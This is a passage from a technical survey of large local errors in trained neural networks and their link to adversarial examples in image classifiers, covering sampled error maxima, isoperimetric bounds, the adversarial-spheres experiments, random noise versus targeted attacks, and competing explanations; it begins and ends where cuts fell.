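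The cause of the spikes is unclear. Adcock and Dexter mention overfitting, the difficulty of training larger networks and accumulated rounding errors as possible reasons why very large networks brought little improvement. Higher numerical precision didn't always help, since it made a 20-layer network less accurate on one of the smooth targets. The largest weights were similar in size in networks with severe artefacts and in narrower ones without them, so weight size didn't identify the affected networks. Most of the trained networks were stable, and all of them started from the same random seed, so the study doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often spikes occur.

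Adcock and Dexter mainly report relative L^2 errors, meaning the L^2 error divided by the L^2 size of the target, although Berner and colleagues cite their work as a systematic study of large local errors. Adcock and Dexter avoided the uniform error because some of their targets jump from 0 to 1. A ReLU network is continuous, so its uniform error near such a jump is at least 1/2, however well it fits the rest of the target.

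The L^2 results still help to distinguish a lack of data from a failure of training. On a very smooth function of eight variables, the networks never got beyond three correct digits, while polynomials fitted with compressed sensing reached nearly eight. The samples were therefore sufficient for a method suited to smooth functions, and standard training failed to make good use of them. But on a rougher function of eight variables, the polynomials had an error of roughly 0.02, and the best networks had about a fifth of that.

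Later work suggests that added spikes are a familiar problem. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026), which develops provable bounds on quantities such as the L^p norm of a network, includes an experiment with a smooth function of two variables. The deep tanh networks in that experiment were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, specifically to avoid "spiky approximations". The wide, shallow networks were trained without it.

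Morrow, Penwarden and colleagues (2025), in *SUPN*, compared more than 16,000 trained models on functions of one, two and ten variables. Their design, which has a single hidden layer with a learnable polynomial inside each unit, often had lower error than deep networks with a similar number of coefficients, and its results varied less. They note that the result of training a large network can depend on its random starting weights, so a single plotted run may not be representative.

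### Recovering a network from its outputs

In *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights*, Fiedler, Fornasier and colleagues (2021) tested whether a better algorithm can avoid these errors when the target is itself a network. Their targets were random tanh networks with 50 inputs and ten outputs. They used standard training to fit a student with the same architecture as the target, with $50^2$ samples per target unit (for example, 250,000 samples for 100 units). They then measured the relative mean squared error and relative largest error on 100,000 random test points.

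The paper's introduction says such students generally have a good mean squared error, but their uniform error levels off at a less satisfactory value. In the main comparison, however, standard training did badly on both measures for every architecture, which looks more like a general failure to learn the target than a small hidden region of error. The result is therefore not evidence that the networks missed or added spikes.

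Fiedler and colleagues' own method reads the weights out of the target's second derivatives. It works in four steps:

1. Query the target at closely spaced points to estimate its matrices of second derivatives near one input.
2. Find the space that these matrices span. Each of them is approximately a weighted sum of matrices $v v^\top$, where the vectors $v$ combine weights from successive layers.
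3. Search this space for matrices of the form $v v^\top$, and so recover the vectors.
4. Assign the vectors to layers and fit the few remaining coefficients by gradient descent on 10,000 samples.

The resulting networks had far smaller errors on both measures than networks trained the standard way, with a comparable number of queries. Standard training also did much better when it started from the recovered weights. As with the polynomials, the data contained enough information, but standard training did not extract it.

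This doesn't contradict the worst-case bound that Grohs and Trödler proved for tanh networks, because the weight vectors here are random and point in clearly different directions. The method also requires the number of units in each layer, and for networks with more than three layers the experimenters had to specify which layer each weight belonged to. It fails for ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

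### Why a sampled maximum is too small

All the uniform errors above are maxima over a finite set of test points. Such a maximum can't exceed the true one, and it falls short whenever the worst input is not in the test set. For $N$ test points $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\max_i e(x_i) \;\le\; \sup_x e(x) \;\le\; \max_i e(x_i) + \Lambda h.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a Lipschitz constant of the error and $h$ is the fill distance, the largest distance from any input in the domain to its nearest test point. The right-hand inequality would let test results guarantee a bound on the error over the whole domain, but it is hard to use. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026), which derives a similar bound, notes that the smoothness constants it requires are rarely available for trained networks and that certifying a fill distance takes a lot of computation beyond a few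 dimensions.

How far a sampled maximum falls below the true maximum depends mainly on the dimension. In one dimension, the $2^{24}$ test points of Berner and colleagues typically leave no gap much wider than a millionth, so the sampled maximum should be close to the true one. In three dimensions, the same number of uniformly random points misses a given cube of side 0.0035 about half the time. In 50 dimensions, 100,000 uniformly random points miss a given cube spanning 79% of every coordinate's range about half the time, because the cube fills about 7 millionths of the domain's volume.

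The largest error in a test sample is better understood as a high percentile of the error than as its true maximum. With 95% confidence, the inputs with larger errors have a total probability below about $3/N$, as with the clean test run for the bad cube. The sampled maximum tends to rise with the number of test points $N$, so results from studies with different $N$ are not directly comparable. It also tends to underestimate the true maximum, while estimates of the average error don't have this downward bias, so the true ratio of uniform to average error is probably larger than the measured one. The direction of the bias is less certain for the relative largest error of Fiedler and colleagues, because they divide by the largest output in the test set, which is also a sampled maximum.

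### Measurements in scientific computing

Networks that solve differential equations are a natural source of newer measurements, since a trusted numerical solver can supply the correct answer. But most of the errors reported for them are also averages. *U-HNO* (2026), which proposes a network for predicting how physical systems change over time, calls the relative L^2 error the standard measure for such models and argues that a single number is inadequate. It adds measures such as errors in the derivatives and in separate frequency bands. These can expose a poor fit to fine detail, but they are still averages.

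*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) does report largest errors. On 200 test problems for the one-dimensional Poisson equation, which describes, for instance, the steady temperature along a heated rod, a ReLU model had a mean relative L^2 error of 0.025, and the largest error on each problem averaged 0.00083. The second number is smaller only because the L^2 error is divided by the size of the solution and the largest error is not, so the two numbers don't give a ratio like the one in the teacher–student experiment.

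The "largest error" here also measures only part of what a uniform guarantee would require in operator learning, where each input is a whole function. It is the largest error over a grid of 64 output points for each test problem, averaged over the 200 problems. A model could fail completely on one problem in 10,000 and barely change this average. A uniform error would also be the maximum over all input functions, and 200 examples cover very little of that space.

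### From small experiments to large models

Experiments with low-dimensional synthetic targets show that a network can fit noiseless data almost perfectly and still be wrong between the samples. Mislabelled data can't explain these errors, and dense testing can locate them precisely. The experiments don't give a rate for such errors that would carry over to image classifiers or language models. Those with smooth targets used small, fully connected networks and at most a few thousand samples, and Adcock and Dexter caution that other architectures and loss functions might do better.

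Higher input dimension could make large local errors either more or less of a problem. The training data for large models is far sparser relative to the full input space, which leaves more room for the network to miss spikes or add them. But real inputs occupy only a small part of that space, and an error where no input ever occurs does no harm unless someone searches for it.

With real data, researchers also can't compare the network with the correct function at every input, so they often can't tell whether the network has missed a spike or added one. Photographs are a partial exception, because people can usually judge that a faint change in the pixels leaves the correct label the same. If the classifier's output jumps anyway, the correct function has no matching jump, so adversarial examples resemble added spikes.

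## How does a small error region produce adversarial examples?

Suppose a network gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and labels it "cat" if the score is above 0.5 and "truck" otherwise. For one photograph of a cat, the correct score is 0.95 and the network returns 1.00. After a faint change in the pixels, the correct score is 0.90 but the network returns 0.10. The network's score fell by 0.9 while the correct score fell by only 0.05, so the network must be badly wrong about the changed picture.

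The triangle inequality turns this into a general bound. For any network $f$, correct function $u$ and inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$e(x') \ge |f(x') - f(x)| - |u(x') - u(x)| - e(x).$$

In the example, the error at the changed picture must be at least $0.9 - 0.05 - 0.05 = 0.8$, which is the gap between 0.90 and 0.10. The bound holds for any data and any network, but it is useful only if the correct output hardly changes.

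Definitions of an adversarial example differ on whether the classifier must be wrong about the changed input. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions, which require the classifier's label for the changed input to differ from its label for the original, from the true label of the original, or from the true label of the changed input. Only the third guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the changed input. All three agree if the classifier labels the original correctly and the change does not alter the true label, as with faint changes to photographs.

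They can disagree widely elsewhere. In one experiment, a string of 100 bits counts as positive if certain bits, say 20 of them, are all 1. Positive strings are so rare that the training data almost never contained one, so a standard learning algorithm kept its initial rule that all 100 bits must be 1. A random string has about 50 zeros, so changing the algorithm's prediction takes about 50 flips. But only about 10 of those zeros are among the 20 bits that matter. Flipping these makes the string truly positive while the prediction stays negative, as with a missed spike in the correct output.

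### When a small uniform error rules out adversarial examples

The margin is the distance between the correct score and the threshold of 0.5. It is 0.45 for the original photograph and 0.40 for the changed one. A network with a uniform error below 0.40 would score both above 0.5, so this adversarial example could not exist. More generally, no attack of size $\delta$ on $x$ can succeed if, at every input within distance $\delta$ of $x$, the correct score stays on the same side of the threshold and the margin is larger than the network's uniform error.

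Near the border between two classes, the margin shrinks to zero and the guarantee no longer holds. If the correct score instead jumps from 0 to 1 at the border, no ReLU network can have a small uniform error, so the guarantee must exclude a strip around the border.

Even a perfect classifier assigns different labels on either side of a class boundary, so inputs near the boundary have close neighbours with the other label. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses adversarial examples of this kind. They exist at zero test error purely because of the geometry of the problem, so no reduction in uniform error would remove them. They count as adversarial only under definitions that ignore the true label of the changed input.

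### Why a rare error region can lie close to most inputs

The triangle inequality doesn't explain why attackers find a large error next to almost every photograph. In ten dimensions, we can reasonably expect most inputs to be far from errors if errors are rare. The bad cube of side 0.1 had a volume of $10^{-10}$, and most of the unit cube is far from it.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. In that many dimensions, a cube of volume $10^{-10}$ has a side of $10^{-10/3072} \approx 0.9925$, so it spans more than 99% of each coordinate's range. If this cube sits in a corner of the unit cube, a uniformly random point falls outside its range in only about 23 coordinates, by less than 0.0075 in each. The random point is about 0.02 from the smaller cube, while two random points are typically about 23 apart.

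Would another shape keep its distance? For Gaussian data there is an exact answer. Let the inputs have $n$ independent coordinates, each following a standard normal distribution, and let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, in the form that *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses, concerns any region $A$ and the larger region $A_\eta$ of all points within distance $\eta$ of it:

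$$\text{if } P(A) = \Phi(a), \quad\text{then}\quad P(A_\eta) \ge \Phi(a + \eta).$$

For an error region with a probability of 1%, $a$ is about −2.33, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. The average distance to an error is also at most about 2.33. A random input has length $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, so changing it by about 4% of its length is enough, on average, to reach an error.

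The shape that stays furthest from typical inputs is a half-space, such as the points whose first coordinate is below −2.33. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) credits the first proof of this to Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974. A typical input's first coordinate is around 0, so an attacker needs to change it by about 2.33 and doesn't need to change the other 3,071 coordinates. Splitting the error region between the two ends of the axis, where the first coordinate is below −2.58 or above 2.58, keeps its probability at 1% but reduces the average distance to about 1.8.

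The dimension doesn't appear in the inequality at all. It matters only because typical inputs get longer as coordinates are added, while the distance to the error region stays the same. The bound also grows very slowly as errors become rarer:

| Probability of the error region | Bound on the average distance | As a share of a typical input's length ($n$ = 3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 2.33 | 4% |
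| $10^{-4}$ | 3.72 | 7% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 6.36 | 11% |
| $10^{-100}$ | 21.3 | 38% |
| $10^{-1000}$ | 67.8 | 122% |

Doubling the distance from 2.33 to 4.65 requires cutting the error probability by a factor of about 6,000. At an error probability of $10^{-1000}$, the bound exceeds the length of the input and no longer rules anything out.

Most of the bumps in the sample-complexity proof of Berner and colleagues are too narrow for this argument. In their fifteen-dimensional example, each cell had a probability below $10^{-146}$. A region that rare can be at a distance of about 26 from a typical Gaussian input, whose length in fifteen dimensions is only about 4. Isoperimetry therefore connects adversarial examples to errors that are rare, but not this rare, and doesn't imply that a typical input is near a very narrow bump.

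### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Adversarial Spheres*, also titled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using data for which they knew the correct answer everywhere. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions. Half are drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius 1 and half from a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the model must tell which sphere a point is on.

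A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million test points. An attack then moved points in small steps that increased the network's loss, putting each point back on its sphere after every step so that its correct label could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions, though this doesn't prove that there were none.

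A simpler network shows how such errors can coexist with near-perfect accuracy. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, it too passed the test on 20 million points without an error, yet most of its 500 coefficients were outside that range. On the inner sphere the squared coordinates add up to 1, and for a random point each is about 1/500. The sum is then close to the average of the $\alpha_i$, so individual wrong coefficients cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is above 1, and there the network is wrong. Gilmer and colleagues give this network's estimated error rate as $10^{-20}$ in one place and $10^{-11}$ in another, but either is far too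 small for random testing to detect.

They also took a version in which every coefficient was correct and trained it for average performance. The average loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

Their theorem applies the isoperimetric argument to the sphere. A single coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is roughly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, so the distances shrink by that factor. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

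$$\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. In 500 dimensions this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and 0.23 for one in ten million.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks to see how close they come to this limit, using three architectures, five training set sizes and four random starts for each combination. At every stage of training where a million samples were enough to measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed nearly the same curve as the ellipsoid network. These networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed, so on this dataset robustness can improve substantially only if the error rate falls by orders of magnitude. The comparison leaves out the most accurate networks because their error rates were too low to measure.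 The attack may also have missed the nearest errors, which would make the true distances shorter than the measured ones.

### Flipping bits

Diochnos and colleagues proved a similar result for strings of $n$ bits in which every string is equally likely. Here the size of an attack is the number of bits it flips. For any classification task and any classifier with an error rate of 1%, an attacker who can flip about $1.17\sqrt n$ bits can reach an error from half of all strings. About $2.34\sqrt n$ flips are enough for 99% of them. For strings of 3,072 bits, these limits are about 65 and 130 flips.

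A random string of $n$ bits has $n/2$ ones on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt n/2$. The error region that stays furthest from typical strings is a Hamming ball, such as the set of all strings with unusually few ones. If it contains 1% of strings, its edge is 2.33 standard deviations below the average, or about $1.17\sqrt n$ flips from a typical string. This estimate holds for large $n$. A looser bound, which holds for every $n$, is that half of the strings are within $1.52\sqrt n$ flips of an error.

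In this result, a changed input counts as an adversarial example only if the classifier's prediction differs from the changed input's true label. The theorem doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, which has no error region.

### What if the data are less evenly spread?

The results so far assume independent Gaussian coordinates with equal spread, uniform points on a sphere, or uniformly random bits. Diochnos and colleagues point out that the proved bounds don't cover the distributions that produce images or voices. For Gaussian data with unequal spread, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) generalises the inequality. With Euclidean distances, the bound becomes 2.33 times the largest standard deviation in any direction. If the data vary a lot in one direction, an error region at the far end of that direction can be far from most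 inputs.

MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of handwritten digits, which vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contains 1% of these pictures and is on average 6.59 away from a picture. They also trained a convolutional network with a similar error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest error was on average only 1.3 away. The geometry of the dataset therefore doesn't require errors to be this close, so something about the network must account for the difference.

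*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* considers classes inside a unit cube and assumes that no class is too concentrated anywhere. If the density of a class never exceeds $U$ and the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class, a random member is either already misclassified or within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of a different label with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

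The theorem applies even to perfect classifiers, because it counts any change of label. But $U$ can be enormous. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) estimated the volume that image classes occupy by fitting a box around each. For pictures of vegetable seeds, the average volume was about $e^{-0.80n}$ at 32 × 32 pixels and $e^{-2.91n}$ at 96 × 96. Even at the lower resolution, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the attacker can change the colour values by at least about 0.5 (root mean square) on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas real attacks need changes of around 0.01 or less.

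These volumes are rough estimates. The boxes required more pictures than there are dimensions, so the researchers made at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals. This could make the classes look more concentrated than they are. Even if the classes are concentrated, a robust classifier is possible only if they are also far enough apart.

Attacks nevertheless got easier as the resolution rose. For EfficientNet, a standard image classifier, with JPEG compression as a defence, the mean squared change needed to cause errors on 90% of the seed pictures fell from $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$ at 64 × 64 pixels to $6.6 \times 10^{-6}$ at 400 × 400. This is a 4.4-fold drop. It would have been 39-fold if the Euclidean distance to the nearest error had stayed fixed, as in the Gaussian case. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from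 the geometry of the data or from the architecture of the networks.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoid the problem by creating the required distribution. They take one correctly classified picture and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. The noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution whatever natural pictures look like. If the classifier misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of them, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, this maximum is 0.23, while the noise moves a CIFAR-10 picture by about 5.5. For the five image classifiers they tested, the distances that an attack found were close to the maximum.

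The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean picture they were made from. If the decision boundary is flat, the same formula also gives the exact distance from the clean picture to the nearest error, and Ford and colleagues found distances close to this prediction for most of the test pictures. For example, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". With a flat boundary, the nearest "poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246 from the clean photograph, and an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label was allowed, an attack found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) error at 0.024. The flat-boundary prediction is therefore a good guide to the typical distance but can be off by a factor of ten for a single picture.

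### Why random noise rarely finds these errors

If the decision boundary is flat, random noise that makes the model err 1% of the time moves a CIFAR-10 picture about 24 times as far as an attack has to. The noise has to be this much larger because it is spread over 3,072 coordinates, and only its component perpendicular to the boundary helps to cross it. With noise only ten times as large as the attack, the error rate drops to about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$.

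Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a bound for noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance $\varepsilon$ from the input, the probability of crossing it is at most

$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

They also tested trained networks, training a separate one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. They attacked the correctly classified pictures by following the gradient, the direction in which the loss grows fastest. Over a set of these pairs, the median share of test pictures that were vulnerable was about 90%. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable picture, with the radius set to a multiple of the successful attack's size.

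| Noise radius relative to the attack | Bound per random change, flat boundary | Vulnerable test pictures that at least one of 2,000 changes flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | below $10^{-192}$ | 0.17% |
| 5 times | $3 \times 10^{-28}$ | 2.57% |
| 10 times | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 40.57% |

Random noise missed most of the vulnerabilities, but it found far more than the formula allows. At ten times the attack's size, 2,000 random changes should flip at most about 0.02% of the pictures. One likely reason for the excess is that the attack searched in a single direction and overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the nearest error is half as far away, the bound for each change rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 100. Curved boundaries may also contribute. The gap between the attack and random noise was wider on ImageNet, whose pictures have about 150,000 colour values at the size used.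 An attack on the pre-trained network ResNet50 succeeded on 94% of pictures, and noise ten times as large flipped only 2.5% of those vulnerable pictures.

Sutton and colleagues trace adversarial examples to the margin, the distance between the data and the decision boundary. In one of their models, each class is uniformly distributed in a ball of radius 1, and the two centres are 0.1 apart. The classifier splits the space with a plane halfway between them. In 10,000 dimensions, it mislabels fewer than 2 points in a million, because almost all of each ball's volume lies near the slice through its centre parallel to the plane, 0.05 away from it. A targeted change of length 0.1 therefore flips the label of all but about 2 points in a million. But a random change drawn from a ball of that radius produces a wrong label with probability at most about 3 in 100,000.

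But this classifier is the best possible one for the data, and a point that crosses the plane may well land in the other class's ball. The new label can then be right, so the model explains why noise fails to cross a nearby boundary but doesn't show that the classifier has a large pointwise error there. When Sutton and colleagues modelled the classes as two half-balls with no gap between them, random changes flipped labels at a rate that stayed above zero however high the dimension. A gap between typical inputs and the boundary makes noise less likely to flip labels, so tests with noise don't reveal how close the boundary is.

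### Networks that have not been trained

This sensitivity may not require training. Several theorems show that in untrained networks with random weights, the sign of the output, which serves as the label, changes within a short distance of a given input. These networks have no correct function to match.

Daniely (2025) proved this for convolutional networks in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*. These networks, the standard design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position. The input at each position is a vector, and rotating all of these vectors in the same way doesn't change the probability of each label, because the random weights favour no direction. If the activation function is odd, as tanh is, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. So half of an input's rotated versions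 get each label, excluding any with an output of exactly zero. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that most of these versions are close to one with the other label.

The distance is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$ times the input's length. For a fully connected tanh network with 3,072 inputs, all of which count as channels, the explicit bound shows that, with 95% probability, the label changes within a distance of about 20% of the input's length. The bound for convolutional networks is uninformative for colour pictures because they have only three channels per position. A second theorem covers ReLU networks of constant depth, also with many channels. Neither theorem gives a method for finding the nearby input with a different label.

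Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single step along the gradient changes the label with a probability of at least 95%. This step is shorter than the distances in earlier results. If most of the input's values are not close to zero, the step's length relative to the input is of order $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the total number of values across all positions. Up to a constant factor, no shorter change would generally be enough.

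A simplified version of their proof, with many tiny steps instead of one, combines three facts that hold with high probability. The output at the starting point is at most some constant $a$ in absolute value. The gradient there has a length of at least $C$. Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so its length stays above $2C/3$. Following it for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore changes the output by at least

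$$\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3} > a,$$

which is enough to reverse the sign. The theorem requires smooth activations, constant depth, layers that don't widen much and a minimum number of channels. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that it also holds for ReLU.

These results mean that flawed data or overfitting can't be the only source of such sensitivity, since it is present before training. The proofs don't cover how training changes the weights, so they don't establish how much of the sensitivity remains afterward. They also differ from the result in *Adversarial Spheres*. In Daniely's argument for odd activations, each label covers half of the rotated inputs, so the nearby region with the other label is not rare.

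## Are the regions where classifiers fail really small?

A region of inputs can be small in three senses. It can have a low probability under the data distribution, take up a small share of the volume of all possible inputs, or have a small diameter, meaning that no two of its points are far apart. These often go together in one or two dimensions, but in the 3,072-dimensional cube of possible CIFAR-10 pictures, a region can be very small by one measure and very large by another.

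A set of pictures can be small by one measure and large by another. Pictures whose first colour value lies between 0.5 and 0.5000000001 fill only $10^{-10}$ of the cube's volume, but two of them can be 55 apart, almost as far as opposite corners. Pictures that look like random static fill nearly the whole cube, yet their probability under any realistic distribution of photographs is practically zero. If one in a hundred scanned documents is a blank page, a tiny ball around the blank page has a probability of 1% but hardly any volume.

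The bumps in the sample-complexity proof of Berner and colleagues are small in all three senses. In the isoperimetric argument, the error region only has to be small in probability, so it can be an unbounded half-space.

### Pockets or broad regions

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* describes adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" and compares them to the rational numbers, which have a total length of zero but lie arbitrarily close to every real number. This would explain why test sets miss adversarial examples even though attackers find one next to almost every picture. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the analogy with a classifier that is wrong on every rational number and right on all others, and asks why a trained network would learn such a strange rule.

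A ReLU network's pockets of error can't literally take up almost no volume and also come arbitrarily close to every input. The network's score is continuous, so any input with a score on the wrong side of the threshold is surrounded by a ball of such inputs. The network also has finitely many linear pieces, so the inputs that get a particular label form a finite number of flat-sided regions. These regions can come arbitrarily close to every point only if they fill the entire volume. However, there could still be a great many very thin pockets.

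Christian Szegedy, the first author of the pocket paper, soon co-wrote a rival account. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed behaviour that is too linear. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with weights $w_i$ of average size $m$. An attacker who shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by

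$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n.$$

Suppose a linear score has $n$ inputs, with weights all of size about $m$. Shifting each input by $\pm\varepsilon$ at random changes the score by only about $\varepsilon m \sqrt n$. With 3,072 inputs, a targeted change, in which every shift pushes the score the same way, has about 55 times the effect. The failures of a linear score lie beyond a plane, in a very wide region, so the direction of the change matters much more than its exact end point.

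To test this on real networks, Goodfellow and colleagues moved each input a single step in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, this raised one network's error rate to 87%. When they varied the step size for a handwritten digit, the wrong labels persisted over a wide range, which would not happen if the errors were confined to a tiny pocket. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, reports that Gu and Rigazio also found the pockets to be relatively large and locally continuous.

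*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear pieces between a picture and its adversarial version and found many, more than in random directions. This contradicts the simplest version of the linear account, which assumes that both pictures lie on the same linear piece. The network could still be approximately linear between them, because a line with many slight kinks can be nearly straight. The result also doesn't support the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets, because the wrong labels still extend over a wide range.

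### Features that people don't use

A third explanation is that the failures are a side effect of networks learning useful patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that pictures contain patterns that predict the label well but that people don't notice, and that a small change to the picture can reverse these patterns. Training for accuracy rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, including these.

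In their main experiment, they built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a picture of, say, a cat, changed it slightly so that a standard network labelled it "dog", and stored it with that label. Then they trained a new network only on such pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. If the changes had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing about real dogs.

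With randomly chosen target labels, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A small part of this may come from visible features that leaked into the changes. In a second version, every class had a fixed wrong target, so a network that relied on visible features would have learned the wrong label for each class, but accuracy was still 43.7%. At least some adversarial changes therefore carry information about the real classes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the failures are isolated spikes.

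Researchers dispute how real these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that they become largely useless in self-supervised training, where a network learns from unlabeled pictures, and calls them shortcuts specific to one way of training. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify real pictures. Some failures may therefore be quirks of a single network.

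### Why attacks transfer between networks

An attack computed for one network often fools another. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported this from the start, although the rates could be modest. Digits altered to fool a network with 100 units per layer fooled it every time, and they fooled a network with 200 units per layer 6.6% of the time. Digits altered to fool the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Random noise with a larger average size than these alterations fooled neither network.

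Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, so the networks' failing regions overlap. If the failures were spikes that arose by chance from a network's starting weights, two networks would have them in different places. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the overlap to similar weights, since networks trained on the same task learn similar functions, while Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to shared features. They trained five architectures on the seemingly mislabelled pictures, and the original attacks most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those pictures.

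*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested a more specific mechanism. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions representing them overlap, and evidence for one concept also changes the readings of others. In one of the paper's small networks, seven classes had to share two dimensions. The correct label was known for every input because it was the class with the most evidence.

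The share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% when the inputs were independent and each training run arranged the classes differently to 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for such failures but not necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that superposition may be the primary explanation for them.

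*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) summarises evidence that the regions where classifiers fail are contiguous and extend in many dimensions, close to the real data but outside it. If so, real inputs would rarely fall in these regions, even though their diameter isn't small. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is less direct evidence and doesn't establish how large the regions are, because two networks can share a thin region as easily as a thick one.

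### The space of confident "cats"

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that the regions are huge. They study a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, the set of all inputs that the network assigns to the class with probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly adjust the colour values in the direction that increases the log-probability of, say, "cat". They clip the values to the allowed range after each step and stop once the probability passes 0.9.

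They then estimate the dimension of the resulting set of pictures in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances along the principal axes, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

which equals 1 if all the variance lies along one axis and $D$ if every axis has the same share. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances from each sample to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In high dimensions these two distances are nearly equal. With too few samples this method underestimates the dimension, so its values for networks are lower bounds.

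| CIFAR-10 pictures | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident inputs, standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confident inputs, most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The paper's headline comparison of 3,060 with 20 uses one number from each column, but the gap is large on either measure. It is even larger on ImageNet, where a standard network's confident inputs had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, a string of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

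Salvatore and colleagues infer that the "cat" region fills so much of the space that every picture is close to it. Their two predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had confident regions of lower dimension, and as the dimension fell, the squared distance from the noise picture to the sample grew from near zero to about 600. (The squared distance between two random pictures is 512.) For a few classes of the most robust networks, the samples looked like horses, dogs or deer instead of noise.

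### Does a high dimension mean a large volume?

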